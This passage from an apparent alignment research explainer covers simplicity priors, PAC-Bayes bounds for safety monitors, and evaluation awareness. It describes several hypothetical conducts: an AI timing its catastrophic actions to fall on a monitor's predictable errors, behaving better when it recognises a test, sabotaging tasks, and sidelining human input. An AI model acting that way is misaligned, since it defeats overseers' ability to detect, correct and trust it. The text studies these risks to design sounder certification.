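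Another goal of the agenda is a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses, so that proofs about alignment can apply to real systems instead of Solomonoff's ideal learner. An agent using this prior should be able to compute its best plan in time that grows only polynomially with description length. It should also be possible to compute the agent's expected regret, or how much worse it does than an agent that already knows its environment. The approximation to Solomonoff's learner described earlier would not qualify, because its running time grows exponentially with program length.

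Another question is how to build models that "capture simplicity bias without generalisation to harmful concepts". This leads to an objection to simplicity priors.

### Simple rules that depart from human values

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference for simplicity can work against alignment. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A simpler rule may agree with those values on most training examples, and training may favour it even when the data show that it is less accurate.

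Their argument uses singular learning theory. It compares a simple rule with a complex one that matches the intended behaviour more closely. Let Δℓ be the simple rule's extra loss per example and Δλ the difference between the two rules' learning coefficients, a measure of complexity. After n examples, the log of the posterior odds in favour of the simple rule is approximately

Δλ ln n − n Δℓ.

The posterior therefore favours the simple rule while n/ln n is below Δλ/Δℓ. If the complexity difference is 50 and the extra loss is 0.01 nats, this holds up to about 54,500 examples. Here the posterior prefers the simple rule even though it fits the training data worse, whereas in the earlier bird example the two rules fitted equally well.

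The paper adds that pruning and quantisation tend to make the problem worse, because they give up accuracy for lower complexity. PAC-Bayes bounds for monitors involve the same trade-off. With 792 examples, an 80-bit adapter and a training error of 15%, shortening the code by about 12 bits offsets one extra percentage point of error. Suppose a safety policy forbids instructions for making weapons but allows historical discussion of them. If such discussions make up 1% of the data, a monitor that wrongly flags all of them could get the same bound as one that follows the policy, provided its code is about 12 bits shorter.

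More data solves this problem only if the simple rule makes errors on the training data, in which case the term n Δℓ eventually outweighs the other. If the rule fails only in deployment, Δℓ is zero and the posterior puts increasing weight on it. An engineer can help by adding training examples on which the rule fails.

Another reply is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, not ordinary training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this difference but cite an experiment in which training behaved similarly. Small transformers learning a regression task first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. But the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one memorised its examples. The experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that simple solutions are usually the harmful ones.

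The length of a description also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Lamb and colleagues argue that a monitor can adapt to a new policy with a short code because the pretrained model already has most of the required ability. A rule about human values might likewise be short for a model that already represents those values. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that real-world data also contain patterns that people would not want a model to act on. For example, a model might learn that human decisions are often poor and gradually sideline human input.

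### Failures that a system can place

The alignment team at UK AISI raises a different objection. Learning theory usually guarantees success in all but a small fraction ε of cases, and treats the failures as randomly distributed. The worst case for safety is an advanced AI system that can choose when the failures occur.

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, ten of them catastrophic, and is wrong on 0.1% of the million. If the errors fall at random, the monitor will probably catch all ten, with an expected 0.01 misses. If the monitored system can predict the errors, it can choose ten catastrophic actions that the monitor will miss. The error rate is 0.1% in both cases, so a bound on the error rate can't be used to tell them apart.

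Such a system creates one of two problems for Lamb and colleagues' bound. If it starts to exploit the monitor only after certification, its outputs come from a new distribution and the bound does not apply. If it already exploits the monitor during certification, but only rarely, the bound is valid but the sample may miss the behaviour. A sample the size of Aegis has a 75% chance of containing no example of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 outputs.

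Three partial remedies have been proposed. Training can continue during deployment, with a suitable reward model correcting dishonest behaviour as conditions change. This limits the average error but still allows individual failures. Developers could also average over many outputs, so that no single answer determines what happens. A third remedy, "unexploitable search", would randomise the choice among acceptable answers to prevent a system from picking one that serves a hidden goal.

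The Alignment Project agenda also suggests restricting what a system can do in the remaining error cases and letting it abstain from risky ones. These remedies reduce the harm from each failure or the system's control over it, whereas lowering the KL divergence does neither. UK AISI presents all of them as open research problems.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a current source of distribution shift. If a model behaves better in tests than in deployment, the test outputs used to certify a monitor may contain few examples of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. This can happen even if the monitored model's weights never change, because test prompts differ from real ones and the model responds to the difference.

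Recent models are better at recognising evaluations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a developer cannot rely on the model to disclose it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his November 2026 review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

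Developers and evaluators have begun to qualify their results for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and refers readers to its findings on evaluation awareness. According to Transformer, an AI policy publication, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

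It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

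A monitor's measured error can understate its error in deployment if the model it monitors behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model sabotages 0.1% of tasks when it recognises a test and 1% otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. The test sample would then contain sabotage in 0.28% of tasks. If the monitor misses half of all sabotage, these misses add 0.14 percentage points to its measured error but 0.5 points to its error in deployment.

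An invariant monitor does not correct this, because the monitored model changes what it does, not how it words the same content. A better remedy is to draw the certification sample from real deployment conversations and label them afterwards. If the engineer picks the conversations at random and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest, it cannot behave well only in those. The resulting bound covers deployment during the sampling period, and she would need a new sample after the model or its use changes.
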